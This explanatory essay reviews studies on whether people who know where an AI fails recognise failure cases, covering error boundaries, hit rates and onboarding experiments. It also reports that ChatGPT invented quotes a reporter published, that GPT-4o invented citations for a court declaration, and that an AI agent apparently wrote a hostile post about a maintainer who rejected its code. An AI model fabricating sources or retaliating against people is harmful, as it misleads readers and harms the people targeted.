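# Why people who know an AI's failure conditions still miss them on individual cases

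## What does it mean to know where an AI fails, and how could that help on a single case?

An AI system that is right most of the time usually still errs more often on some kinds of cases than on others. A medical classifier may do badly on young patients with low blood pressure, and a language model may do badly on one type of algebra problem. A *failure region* is a describable set of cases on which an AI errs clearly more often than elsewhere, and a *failure description* specifies in words which cases belong to it. Users learn failure descriptions from documentation, experience or *onboarding*, which is training before use that teaches when to rely on an AI and when not to. The hope is that people who know where the AI fails will check its output there and rely on it elsewhere.

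That hope depends on the user noticing that the case on the screen is one of those described, and the description alone cannot ensure this. A *membership judgement* is a decision about whether a given case belongs to a failure region. People who know a failure description by heart can still get this judgement wrong or never make it.

Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, knew one such description very well. In April 2023 he published a long article on why chatbots such as ChatGPT make things up. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) called it a "deep dive" in *7th April 2023*, an entry on his link blog, and said he had helped review it. Nearly three years later Edwards, by then the site's senior AI reporter, published sentences written by ChatGPT as quotes from a living person.

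The person was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular plotting library and the target of a hostile blog post, apparently by an AI agent whose code he had turned down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) relays Edwards's account of the error. He said he was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the blog dealt with harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase for the original wording, and did not check it against the blog. One of the invented sentences included the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace"; 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* looked for it in the blog and did not find it.

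Edwards already knew that chatbots invent things and had explained it in print. He had a fever, so his case is a poor guide to how often healthy people make this mistake. A reporter who asks a chatbot for quotations may well remember that it can make them up. But by his own account, Edwards had asked ChatGPT about another tool's refusal, and the false quotations came as a by-product of that question.

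### What is true of the AI and what the user believes about it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give definitions that keep these two things apart. Their running example is a doctor who must decide whether to put a patient into a costly outpatient programme, with advice from a classifier that predicts whether the patient will soon be back in hospital. Let x be an input (here the patient's data) and h the AI model, so that h(x) is the model's output. The *error boundary* is the function

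f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

which has the value T where the output is right and F where it is wrong. It is easy to confuse with the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the model predicts a return to hospital from those for whom it does not. The user's *mental model* is the user's own idea of which inputs the AI gets right, and in its simplest form it is also a function:

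m: x′ → {T, F}

Here m is T for inputs on which the doctor trusts the AI, and f is T for inputs on which the AI is right. If m is T and f is F, the doctor accepts bad advice, and if m is F and f is T, the doctor rejects good advice.

The prime on x′ indicates that these are the features available to the user, which may differ from those available to the AI. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed tablets, a fact absent from the electronic record. The classifier may use recent test results and trends that the doctor has not looked at. Suppose two patients differ only in one of those trends, and the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. Since x′ is the same for both, m must treat them alike, and the doctor will misjudge the classifier on one of them however carefully she thinks. A *hidden feature* is a property that helps determine whether the AI errs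 but that the user cannot see or judge.

Another difference between the two functions is that f takes the AI's output as an argument, whereas the simple m depends only on the input. Bansal and colleagues allow for a richer mental model that also takes in the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gives a probability instead of a yes or no. This richer model often fits chatbot users, because they read the output before deciding what to do with it. Edwards, for example, had both ChatGPT's sentences and the blog to compare them with.

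Nobody who needs an AI's help knows its error boundary in full. For yes-or-no predictions, anyone who did would know all the answers, because they could reverse every output that the boundary marks as wrong. Users have a much coarser failure description, which will include some cases that the AI gets right and omit some that it gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that a model that "often" fails on a group of cases need not fail on all of them.

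A failure description can also be out of date. In a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust a 95% accurate classifier on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate one that errs on those patients. She can still tell which patients are elderly, but her belief that she can trust the classifier on them is now false. It is more puzzling when people whose description is correct still miss the AI's failures.

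### The steps from a stated condition to a caught error

Between a correct failure description in the user's memory and a better final decision, five things have to happen:

1. The condition comes to mind while the user is dealing with the case.
2. The user perceives the features that the condition mentions.
3. The user judges that a case with these features lies inside the failure region.
4. The user overrides the AI.
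5. The user's own answer is better than the AI's.

An informed user who misses a case goes wrong at one of the first three steps, which together make up recognition. Overriding the AI is separate. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may know the model is likely to be wrong and still defer to it because they have little confidence in their own answer. Overriding also doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the person may be unable to solve the problem. The accuracy of a human and an AI working together is therefore a bad measure of recognition. It can stay flat even when users spot every risky case, if they have no better answer than the AI's.

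Bansal and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the game they built for their experiments. Players inspect objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI. They can accept the advice or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so no player could learn to label the objects unaided. Because the button guarantees the fifth step and skill at the task plays no part, a player's score depends on knowing when to accept the advice.

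The features that signal a likely failure can be hard to see in a particular case, as a second public embarrassment shows. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, wrote an expert declaration in support of Minnesota's law on deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video or audio). In its January 2025 order in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota called him "a credentialed expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation" and excluded the declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes his explanation. He had typed "[cite]" in his notes wherever he meant to add a reference later. As best he could recall, he then pasted the notes into the language model GPT-4o and asked for a paragraph. Hancock meant "[cite]" as a reminder to himself, but it became part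 of the model's input, and the model generated references to fill the gap. When he went through the draft, finished-looking references had replaced "[cite]", the one visible sign that a reference was missing.

Someone can recite a failure description without doing any of the three steps. If asked where the classifier fails, the doctor will correctly answer, "on young patients with low blood pressure". But the question reminded her of the condition, so her answer isn't evidence that she would think of it unprompted, halfway through a clinic. She also doesn't have to notice any actual patient's age and blood pressure. And she can give the answer without ever having decided which patients it covers, such as whether 41 counts as young, or whether a reading counts as low if it is normal for most people but a sharp drop for a particular patient.

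*From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier work on a collaborative game in which users' mental models of an AI had distinct parts covering its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its behaviour on individual outputs. The paper does not report how these parts relate, but if they are separate, a user may understand the AI's knowledge of a topic well and still understand little about its behaviour on a particular output. A description of where an AI fails mostly provides knowledge about topics.

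A better test shows people actual cases and has them say whether each one belongs to the region. This tests perception and judgement but not remembering, because the question reminds them of the region. People need all three steps only when a case comes up without warning in the middle of other work.

### Measuring the region and measuring the user

Whether a failure description is worth knowing depends first on the region. Stringham and colleagues use two quantities:

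coverage = wrong outputs inside the region ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs inside the region ÷ right outputs inside the region

*Coverage* is the share of all the AI's errors that fall inside the region, so it limits how many errors a person can catch by recognizing the region. An *error ratio* of r corresponds to an error rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.5 means one wrong output in three. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as their threshold for a pattern worth teaching. They add that in medical diagnosis even 0.33, or one wrong output in four, may deserve a warning.

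Neither number is enough on its own. On the mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, every subject passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model since replaced. Together the subjects covered 100% of the model's errors, but a warning about all of them doesn't help a user decide which mathematics questions to be wary of. GPT-4o, also since replaced, had the opposite difficulty on a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems. Only one skill passed the threshold, which is easy to remember, but it accounted for just 11.2% of the model's errors, so a user who recognised every problem involving that skill would have had no warning of the other 88.8%.

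Two further quantities describe the user. The *hit rate* is the share of cases inside the region that the user judges to be inside. The *false alarm rate* is the share of cases outside the region that the user judges to be inside. Both are necessary, because a user who flags every case has a hit rate of 100% without having recognised anything. The terms come from signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Those people are trying to detect bad outputs, whereas a user making a membership judgement is trying to detect a kind of case, and the output in such a case may be fine.

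### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 lie in the failure region. The AI is wrong on 60% of the cases inside the region and 5% of those outside, so it makes 60 errors inside and 45 outside, 105 in all. Coverage is 60/105, or 57%, and the error ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. By the standards above, this is an excellent region to know about.

A description of where an AI fails gives a better estimate of the risk on a single case. Without the description, the chance that the AI is wrong on any given case is 10.5%. With it, the chance is 60% for a case known to be inside the failure region and 5% for a case known to be outside.

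Suppose a user who has the description recognizes cases with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. She flags 70 of the 100 cases inside the region and 90 of the 900 outside, for a total of 160. On average, the AI is wrong on 42 of the 70 (60%) and 4.5 of the 90 (5%), so 46.5 of the 160 cases she flags (29%) are AI errors. A user with perfect recognition flags 100 cases, of which 60 are AI errors.

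The 29% looks low for a user who classifies most cases correctly, both inside and outside the region. Part of the reason is that the region is small, so the user wrongly flags more cases outside it (90 of 900) than they correctly flag inside it (70 of 100). The other reason is that the AI is still right 40% of the time inside the region. For this user, a flag raises the estimated risk of an AI error from 10.5% to 29%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 7%.

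Whether 29% justifies an override depends on what mistakes cost. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, a player gains 4 cents for accepting right advice, loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and gets nothing for pressing "compute". If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, accepting is worth 4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p cents on average, so pressing the button is better once p exceeds 20%. The table applies these payoffs to the 1,000 cases, assuming that users press the button on every case they flag. It includes a more suspicious user, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, she tells the two kinds of case apart as well as the first user does, but flags cases on less evidence.

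| User | Cases flagged | AI errors among them | Share of flags that are errors | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | – | $19.00 |
| Hit rate 70%, false alarm rate 10% | 160 | 46.5 | 29% | $21.90 |
| Hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 30% | 360 | 67.5 | 19% | $18.10 |
| Perfect recognition | 100 | 60 | 60% | $27.00 |

The first user gains $2.90 of the $8.00 that perfect recognition would add. She loses more of the rest by overriding right outputs ($2.94) than by letting additional errors through ($2.16). The suspicious user catches more errors than perfect recognition would, because some of her false alarms happen to fall on errors outside the region, but she would have earned more by accepting everything. The number of errors caught is therefore a poor measure of recognition unless the number of flags is also reported.

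All these figures assume that the user is equally likely to recognise a case in the region whether the AI gets it right or wrong, but this may not be true. If the AI were wrong on all 30 cases that the first user misses, her 160 flags would contain 34.5 errors, or 22%. If it were right on all 30, they would contain 64.5, or 40%. Her hit rate and false alarm rate would be the same in both situations.

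## How well do people judge single cases after learning an AI's failure conditions?

Few experiments measure this directly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI made mistakes on easier or harder diagrams and recorded how much 577 people used it. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured overall reliance and leaves open whether people can learn an uneven pattern of errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

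Stringham and colleagues came closer to measuring how well people judge whether a case meets a failure condition. They taught people where a language model tends to fail, then showed them individual exam questions and asked whether they would use the model for each one, without requiring them to answer the questions themselves.

### Exam questions before and after teaching

The 20 participants each went through 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in random order. For each question they chose "would use AI", "would not use AI" or "uncertain", and gave a reason. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, with practice and feedback, before going through the same 20 questions again without feedback. Hussein Mozannar and others had generated the descriptions automatically in a 2023 study. Stringham and colleagues added five questions that fitted none of the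 descriptions, for which the right response was "uncertain".

The researchers marked the responses against the lessons they had taught. If a description listed a kind of question as a weakness, "would not use AI" was the right response to any question of that kind, even if the model answered it correctly. The score therefore measures membership judgement fairly directly, because it depends on whether people matched the question to the right description.

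Of the 20 participants, 18 scored higher after the teaching. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large relative to the spread of scores (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more (0.20) than those with one (0.11). Some participants who gained a lot still had poor final scores, and accuracy after the teaching was as low as 25% for some participants.

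The results also varied greatly by subject. The table gives a selection.

| Kind of question | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
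| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Fits no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Accuracy rose in nine subjects, and the descriptions mentioned all of these except business ethics. It fell in four subjects, none of which the descriptions mentioned.

Participants' predictions of failure fell most on moral scenarios, from 16 questions before the teaching to 3 afterwards. One description had taught them that the model tends to do well on "questions related to sociology". Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants took the moral questions for sociology and trusted the model on them. If so, the teaching made them miss failures they would otherwise have predicted.

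On machine learning and statistics, participants made the opposite error, more often predicting failure when the model would succeed. Predictions of success fell from 7 to 2 on machine learning and from 16 to 10 on statistics. Participants had learned that the model tends to fail on mathematical questions with "quantitative calculations", and they may have put these subjects in that group. Accuracy did not change on high-school computer science, which resembled none of the descriptions, so a description that nearly fitted a question did more harm than having no relevant description.

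How far the participants were at fault is debatable. Statistics questions often involve quantitative calculations, so someone who has just learned to distrust the model on calculations has good reason to be wary. For the moral scenarios, "would not use AI" was the right response even though no description mentioned the subject. The automatic method groups similar questions and then summarises each group in words, and a summary can leave out some of the questions in its group. If that happened here, participants lost marks for following the descriptions they had been taught. The result for moral scenarios also rests on only 25 judgements in each round.

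When a question fitted none of the descriptions, participants recognised this 63% of the time. The other 37% of the time, they gave a definite answer that no lesson supported. Some participants may have mistaken the question for one of the model's strengths, so the 37% isn't quite a false alarm rate.

These questions also make the overall result harder to interpret. Accuracy on them was 0.00 before the teaching, but that is not a fair baseline because participants had no descriptions to compare them with. If these questions made up five of the 20, a rise from 0.00 to 0.63 would add about 0.16 to the average score. The reported gains were 0.11 and 0.20 for the two groups of participants, so a large part of the improvement may be from learning when to answer "uncertain", which is a useful skill.

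The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without any teaching in between, so some of the change in accuracy may have come from practice. But practice alone is unlikely to have raised accuracy on sociology and lowered it on moral scenarios, whereas the content of the descriptions explains both changes. The teaching very probably changed people's judgements, but the size of the average benefit is much less certain.

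Repeating the questions may also have made the task easier than judging new cases. A participant who learned that the model was weak at some subject could remember having just seen a question on it, and so connect the weakness to that question before the second round.

The choice of participants probably helped too. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task, for example by assuming they could consult other resources. The researchers rewrote the instructions but still trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology whom they knew, and those students' friends. These participants could ask questions about the task and had reason to take it seriously.

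Finally, the test itself reminded participants of the failure conditions, and they still often matched a question to the wrong description.

### Having the right lesson and using it

A person can misjudge a case because they never learned the AI's failure conditions, or because they learned them but did not recognize that the case met them. An experiment in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) helps separate these two causes.

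Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, read short Wikipedia passages and answered a question about each. The researchers had removed one sentence from every passage, so participants could not always work out the answer. They could answer themselves or press a button marked "Let AI answer for you". They saw the AI's answer only after pressing the button, so they had to decide whether to press it based only on the question and passage.

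The researchers simulated an AI that answered questions on 11 topics, such as plants, films, politics and universities. It was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Few real systems fail this consistently, but the design suits an experiment because each topic has one correct lesson for users to learn, and that lesson has no exceptions.

Nobody told the participants which topics were which, so they had to work it out from nine *exemplars*, concrete examples that a person can compare with a new case. For each exemplar, participants answered the question or let the AI answer it, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, they saw two contrasting examples that showed how far the lesson extended, along with ten words typical of that group of questions. They then wrote down a lesson about when to use the AI.

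Mozannar and colleagues chose the exemplars using a mathematical model of how people generalise. In this model a person applies the lesson from exemplar zᵢ to a new case z if

K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

where K measures how similar the two cases seem and γᵢ is the similarity the person requires. When several exemplars are similar enough, the person takes a vote among them, with the most similar counting most. When none is, the person falls back on whatever they believed before the training. If γᵢ is too high, the person applies the lesson too narrowly, and if it is too low, too broadly. The difficulty for a teacher is that people set γᵢ for themselves and nobody can observe it.

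In simulations, learners who set every γᵢ correctly came within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible accuracy after 30 exemplars. The gap grew to 9.7 points when the researchers added random error to γᵢ, and it was 16.7 points for learners with no training. In this simulation, misjudging how far each lesson reached removed about a third of the benefit of training.

Of the 50 human participants who received this training, 25 wrote the right lessons, so half had failed to learn the region before the test began. One who succeeded wrote that the AI "is not good at answering questions about plants". Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the form of the question. From the same exemplar, one of them concluded that the AI was bad at "multi-faceted questions about continental species", which would miss most questions about plants. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.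 In a comparison group that saw which words mattered in each example, but not the contrasting examples or the typical words for the region, only 14 of 50 wrote the right lessons.

The test had 15 new questions, seven on topics where the AI was always right and eight on topics where it was always wrong. The participants' own lessons stayed on the screen throughout.

Mozannar and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlapped with the correct answer (the F1 score). The AI alone scored 46.7, which is what seven right answers out of 15 would give. Someone who pressed the button at random would average the same score on the questions they handed over, and someone who followed the right lessons perfectly would score 100. The 25 participants with the right lessons scored 53.4 (95% confidence interval 46.7 to 60.1), so the lower end of the interval equals the score for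 pressing the button at random.

Having the right lesson written down made surprisingly little difference to which questions people handed to the AI, as estimated from the published averages. Participants with the right lessons gave it about 3.7 of the eight questions on topics where it was always wrong, and about 4.3 of the seven on topics where it was always right. Participants with wrong or irrelevant lessons gave it about 4.4 of the eight and 4.4 of the seven. If keeping a question means judging it to be in the failure region, the first group had a hit rate of about 53% and a false alarm rate of 39%, compared with 45% and 37% for the second group.

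However, a decision to keep a question only partly reflects whether the participant thought it belonged to a weak topic. Someone who spots the answer in the passage may type it in even if the AI is good at the topic, which would inflate the false alarm rate. The hit rate would be too low if people who recognise a weak topic still press the button because they have no answer or want to save reading. The results would have been clearer if the experiment had also asked participants which topic each question belonged to.

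Unfamiliar topics do not explain the poor results. The training covered nine of the 11 topics, yet the trained participants as a whole scored only 51.4 on the questions from those nine that they handed to the AI. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because the lessons were on the screen. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people may misapply a rule even when they know it and can see it in writing.

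Participants with the right lessons scored higher overall than those without, 62.8 against 53.5. Most of this advantage came from the questions they answered themselves, on which they scored 73.9 against 60.6. They may have done better on these partly because they chose better questions to keep. The nine-point overall difference cannot be attributed to the lessons alone, because the researchers did not assign people to the two groups. A careful reader is likely both to write a better lesson and to find more answers in a passage.

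### Players who steered around planted failures

A study using a strategy game found better results. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a project on explaining AI to its users, done for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants defended a base in a small custom version of the video game StarCraft II. They could control all the soldiers themselves or hand some to an AI helper.

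The researchers designed the helper to fail in about a third of the attack waves. Under certain conditions, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. One condition was an enemy standing in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of soldiers, called Marines. Other conditions combined the position, health or number of units in different ways.

Participants played without the AI, then with it, and then again after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations improved their understanding of the AI and their results. Players became better at choosing when to switch the AI on, and some also changed the situation so that it would not fail. For example, a player who understood the failure condition about the bottom left quarter could position their units to draw the enemies out of it. Druce and colleagues often saw players do this after the explanations.

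To do so, a player had to remember the condition during a fight, notice that it was met or about to be met, and act in time. People can therefore use a failure description on live cases. The paper doesn't report how often players who understood a condition overlooked it, so there is no hit rate to compare with those above.

The conditions were also easier to recognise in the game. They were exact, and players could check them by looking at the map and counting soldiers. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and their training was thorough. They read explanations aloud, said what the explanations meant, and compared clear examples of good and bad behaviour. The exam takers, by contrast, had to judge whether a moral question counted as sociology, which they could not do by counting.

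Even in the game, some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it, saying it "made no sense" because no human player would fail that way.

### Learning a pattern of errors through practice

Users often have no description of an AI's failures and must learn its weaknesses by using it. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied how well 45 people did this with machine translations of French speech into English. Each participant worked through 16 passages and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI then used the resulting text to answer a question.

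The scoring discouraged people from sending every sentence for retranslation. A correct answer was worth up to 12 points, but the reward shrank with each sentence sent. With four sentences, for example, choosing one reduced it to nine points and choosing all four reduced it to zero. Participants lost six points if they missed the sentence that caused a wrong answer. Han and colleagues then measured *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and what a participant earned. Regret falls only if people find the harmful errors without retranslating too much else.

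Participants improved with practice overall, most clearly when a translation sounded incomplete or unnatural, or when the French recording was noisy or contained words that sound alike. A user can notice signs of these problems in the sentence or the audio. The exception was participants with only basic French, whose regret rose over the session because they tended to flag more sentences to avoid the penalty for a missed error. Like the suspicious user in the worked example above, they didn't get better at telling which sentences needed flagging.

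Topic was the hardest clue to use. The system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science, and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. But average regret was highest for errors linked to topic, and it hardly fell with practice. Han and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to recognise a passage's topic when it was not labelled on the screen.

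Other explanations are possible. Participants knew the two topics but had to discover for themselves that sport was the weaker one, and some may never have done so. Topic was also a poor guide to which sentences to retranslate, because all the sentences in a passage about sport share the same topic. The experiment therefore shows that people had trouble using topic to find errors, but not that they failed to recognise the topic.

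### When understanding the system did not help

In *From Use to Oversight*, people who learned how an AI writing assistant worked noticed fewer of its errors than people who learned only how to use it. In the experiment, 48 people each wrote a cover letter with the assistant. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

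The second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their finished letters contained more errors per word, a moderately large difference (d = 0.67). They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and tended to find the assistant easier to use. The researchers suggest that the explanation may have led people to trust the assistant too much, or that this group may have paid more attention to content than to spelling.

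Participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, but they could not tell which suggestions were faulty from that knowledge or from the longer video. The researchers had placed the errors at random, so there were no failure conditions to learn, and participants could find the mistakes only by reading each suggestion closely. The experiment therefore provides evidence about checking text, but it does not test whether people can match a case to a failure description.

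The longer video may not have caused the extra errors. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that saw the short video but only 42% of the group that saw the long one. A statistical check found no significant effect of native language, but it could easily have missed one in a sample of this size. An earlier pilot with eight people also found the opposite pattern, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% of those accepted after the long one.

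## If someone else does the matching, are the errors caught?

People who have learned where an AI fails often match a case to the wrong failure description or to none. An experimenter can remove that difficulty by attaching each description to every case it covers and to no others. Users no longer have to remember the description or judge whether it applies. They only have to override the AI and give a better answer. If matching were the only obstacle, people who read these labels should catch the AI's errors on the labelled cases.

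### Descriptions on exactly the right cases

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports such an experiment with 225 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake, some sorted satellite images into ten types of scene, and some identified birds from ten species. Within each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same kind of answers with descriptions of the AI's weak spots. The researchers prepared the "AI" answers themselves, so they controlled where the errors fell.

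Everyone labelled 30 cases. On 20 of them, drawn from the whole dataset, the AI was right 95% of the time. The other ten came from two failure regions, five from each.

| Task | Region where the AI was 40% accurate | Region where the AI was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
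| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The two regions held ten cases, including seven of the AI's eight errors (88% coverage). The ratio of errors to correct answers was 7/3, or 2.3, more than four times the threshold that Stringham and colleagues used for a pattern worth teaching. On these ten cases, the third group saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" next to the AI's answer. In the image tasks, the sentence gave the rate at which the AI confused the two classes.

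The descriptions significantly raised accuracy in only one of the six regions, the woodpeckers. People working without the AI could tell the two species apart. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse than that, because they trusted it. People who also saw the description did better than those who saw only the answers. The woodpeckers are the clearest case of people being able to correct an error and needing only to know that they should.

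Cabrera and colleagues attribute the other results to the difficulty of each task. Participants sorted about 90% of the satellite images correctly without help, and they spotted the AI's errors on clouds and golf courses without a warning. Detecting fake reviews was much harder, and people working alone got only 56% right. The researchers think the descriptions were not "actionable" enough for this task, meaning participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

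That explanation is plausible, but the descriptions were more helpful than it suggests. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right about 80% of the time. Participants who reversed the AI's answer on all ten described reviews would have got seven right without any skill at detecting fakes. If they had also accepted its answers on the other 20, they would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. The AI alone scored 73%, and the average participant scored lower than that in every condition. Perhaps people took a low accuracy figure as a reason to judge the review themselves, which on this task was little better than guessing.

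In the review task, the improvement came from the 20 cases without descriptions. On these, people who saw descriptions on other cases were more accurate than people working alone, by 10 to 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Cabrera and colleagues suggest that confining the known errors to named groups made the AI seem more reliable on everything else, so people accepted more of its answers. On the same 20 cases, people who saw the AI's answers without any descriptions were also more accurate than those working alone, by 3 to 24 points. Because the two ranges overlap, it is unclear how much the descriptions added.

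The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit inside the regions, because after exclusions each condition had about 23 people, who judged five cases per region. Participants with descriptions also became about 0.6 points more accurate with each case, so some may have needed time to learn to use them. But that trend covers all 30 cases, so it may instead reflect growing reliance on the AI where it was strong.

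A more serious limitation is that the woodpecker result doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing which cases match a failure description. The people who saw only the AI's answers had never learned the descriptions. Those who saw descriptions learned that the AI confused woodpeckers and also had each woodpecker case pointed out to them, so their advantage could come from either. Separating the two requires comparing people who have all learned the descriptions, only some of whom also get help with the matching.

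### Adding case-by-case advice to training

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their study produced the descriptions that Stringham and colleagues later taught. Each description covered a region where people tended to use the AI badly. For each region, participants in onboarding worked through an example, got feedback, and then saw the description, more examples, and the accuracy of both people and the AI.

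During the test, some participants also saw a recommendation whenever a case fell in one of the regions. It described the region and advised them either to rely on the AI or to ignore it. The trained participants did one part of the test with these recommendations and another without them, in random order. Another group got recommendations but no onboarding.

The study had two tasks and about 50 people per condition. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Participants could press a button to adopt the AI's answer, but were told to do so only if the AI had helped them.

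| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: used the button | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: used the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |
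| Recommendations alone | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |

Onboarding improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (adjusted p = 0.042) and made no difference on exam questions. Trained people did no better when recommendations did the matching for them. Their accuracy was 2.7 points lower on traffic lights and 0.7 points lower on exam questions. These drops may be due to chance, since the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.8 points, but the results provide no evidence that trained people missed errors merely because they failed to recognise the cases.

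We can't conclude that they recognised the cases unaided. The descriptions for the traffic-light task were extremely broad. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car, so nobody could use it to decide which photographs belonged to the region.

The benefit of onboarding in the traffic-light task therefore probably had little to do with recognising regions from their descriptions. Another group practised with feedback but no descriptions, on examples from regions found by a different method, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but it was only 2.2 points below the group with full training. Much of the gain may have come from practice with blurred photographs or a better sense of the AI's general ability.

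### Labels that are wrong or ignored

Cabrera and colleagues knew their labels were accurate because they had planted the errors. The recommendations in the traffic-light task, by contrast, came from an algorithm's estimate of whether the AI or a person would do better on each type of photograph. In a separate simulation, Mozannar and colleagues calculated how accurate people would be if they always followed such advice. They assumed a person who was right on 80% of photographs alone, with errors scattered at random. Following the advice from ten regions brought accuracy to 82.2%.

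In the simulation, always following the recommendations was therefore only about two points more accurate than ignoring the AI. The simulation's settings differed from the experiment's, but the result suggests that the recommendations could add little for people who had already reached 82.6% through onboarding. Advice that is right on average for a region can still be wrong for many of the cases in it, and the algorithm may also have put some photographs in the wrong region.

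The instructions warned participants that the recommendation "is not always correct". How far they followed it seems to have depended on training. Among people who had gone through onboarding, use of the button rose from 25.5% to 66.5% of photographs when recommendations appeared. Among people without onboarding, it rose only from 16.5% to 21.4%. Both groups should have received a similar mix of "rely" and "ignore" advice, so the untrained people apparently disregarded much of the advice to rely on the AI.

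Following the advice more often did not make the trained group more accurate. People and the AI were almost equally good at finding traffic lights (78.5% and 79.0%), so switching to the AI's answer would make little difference unless the advice was very good at identifying the photographs on which to switch.

Recommendations without onboarding had their worst result on exam questions, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8%, though not significantly (adjusted p = 0.101), and each question took about six seconds longer. Mozannar's explanation, in MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, is that people who get only recommendations seem to become confused and that they dislike being told what to do. The experiment did not test either idea. The article also reports that recommendations alone made users perform worse, but on traffic lights their accuracy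 was higher than with no help (81.4% against 77.2%), though not significantly.

### When a recognised error is still hard to correct

A simpler explanation for the exam results is that many participants had no better answer to give. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. A person who rejects the AI's answer and picks one of the others at random will be right with probability

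(1 − a) / (k − 1)

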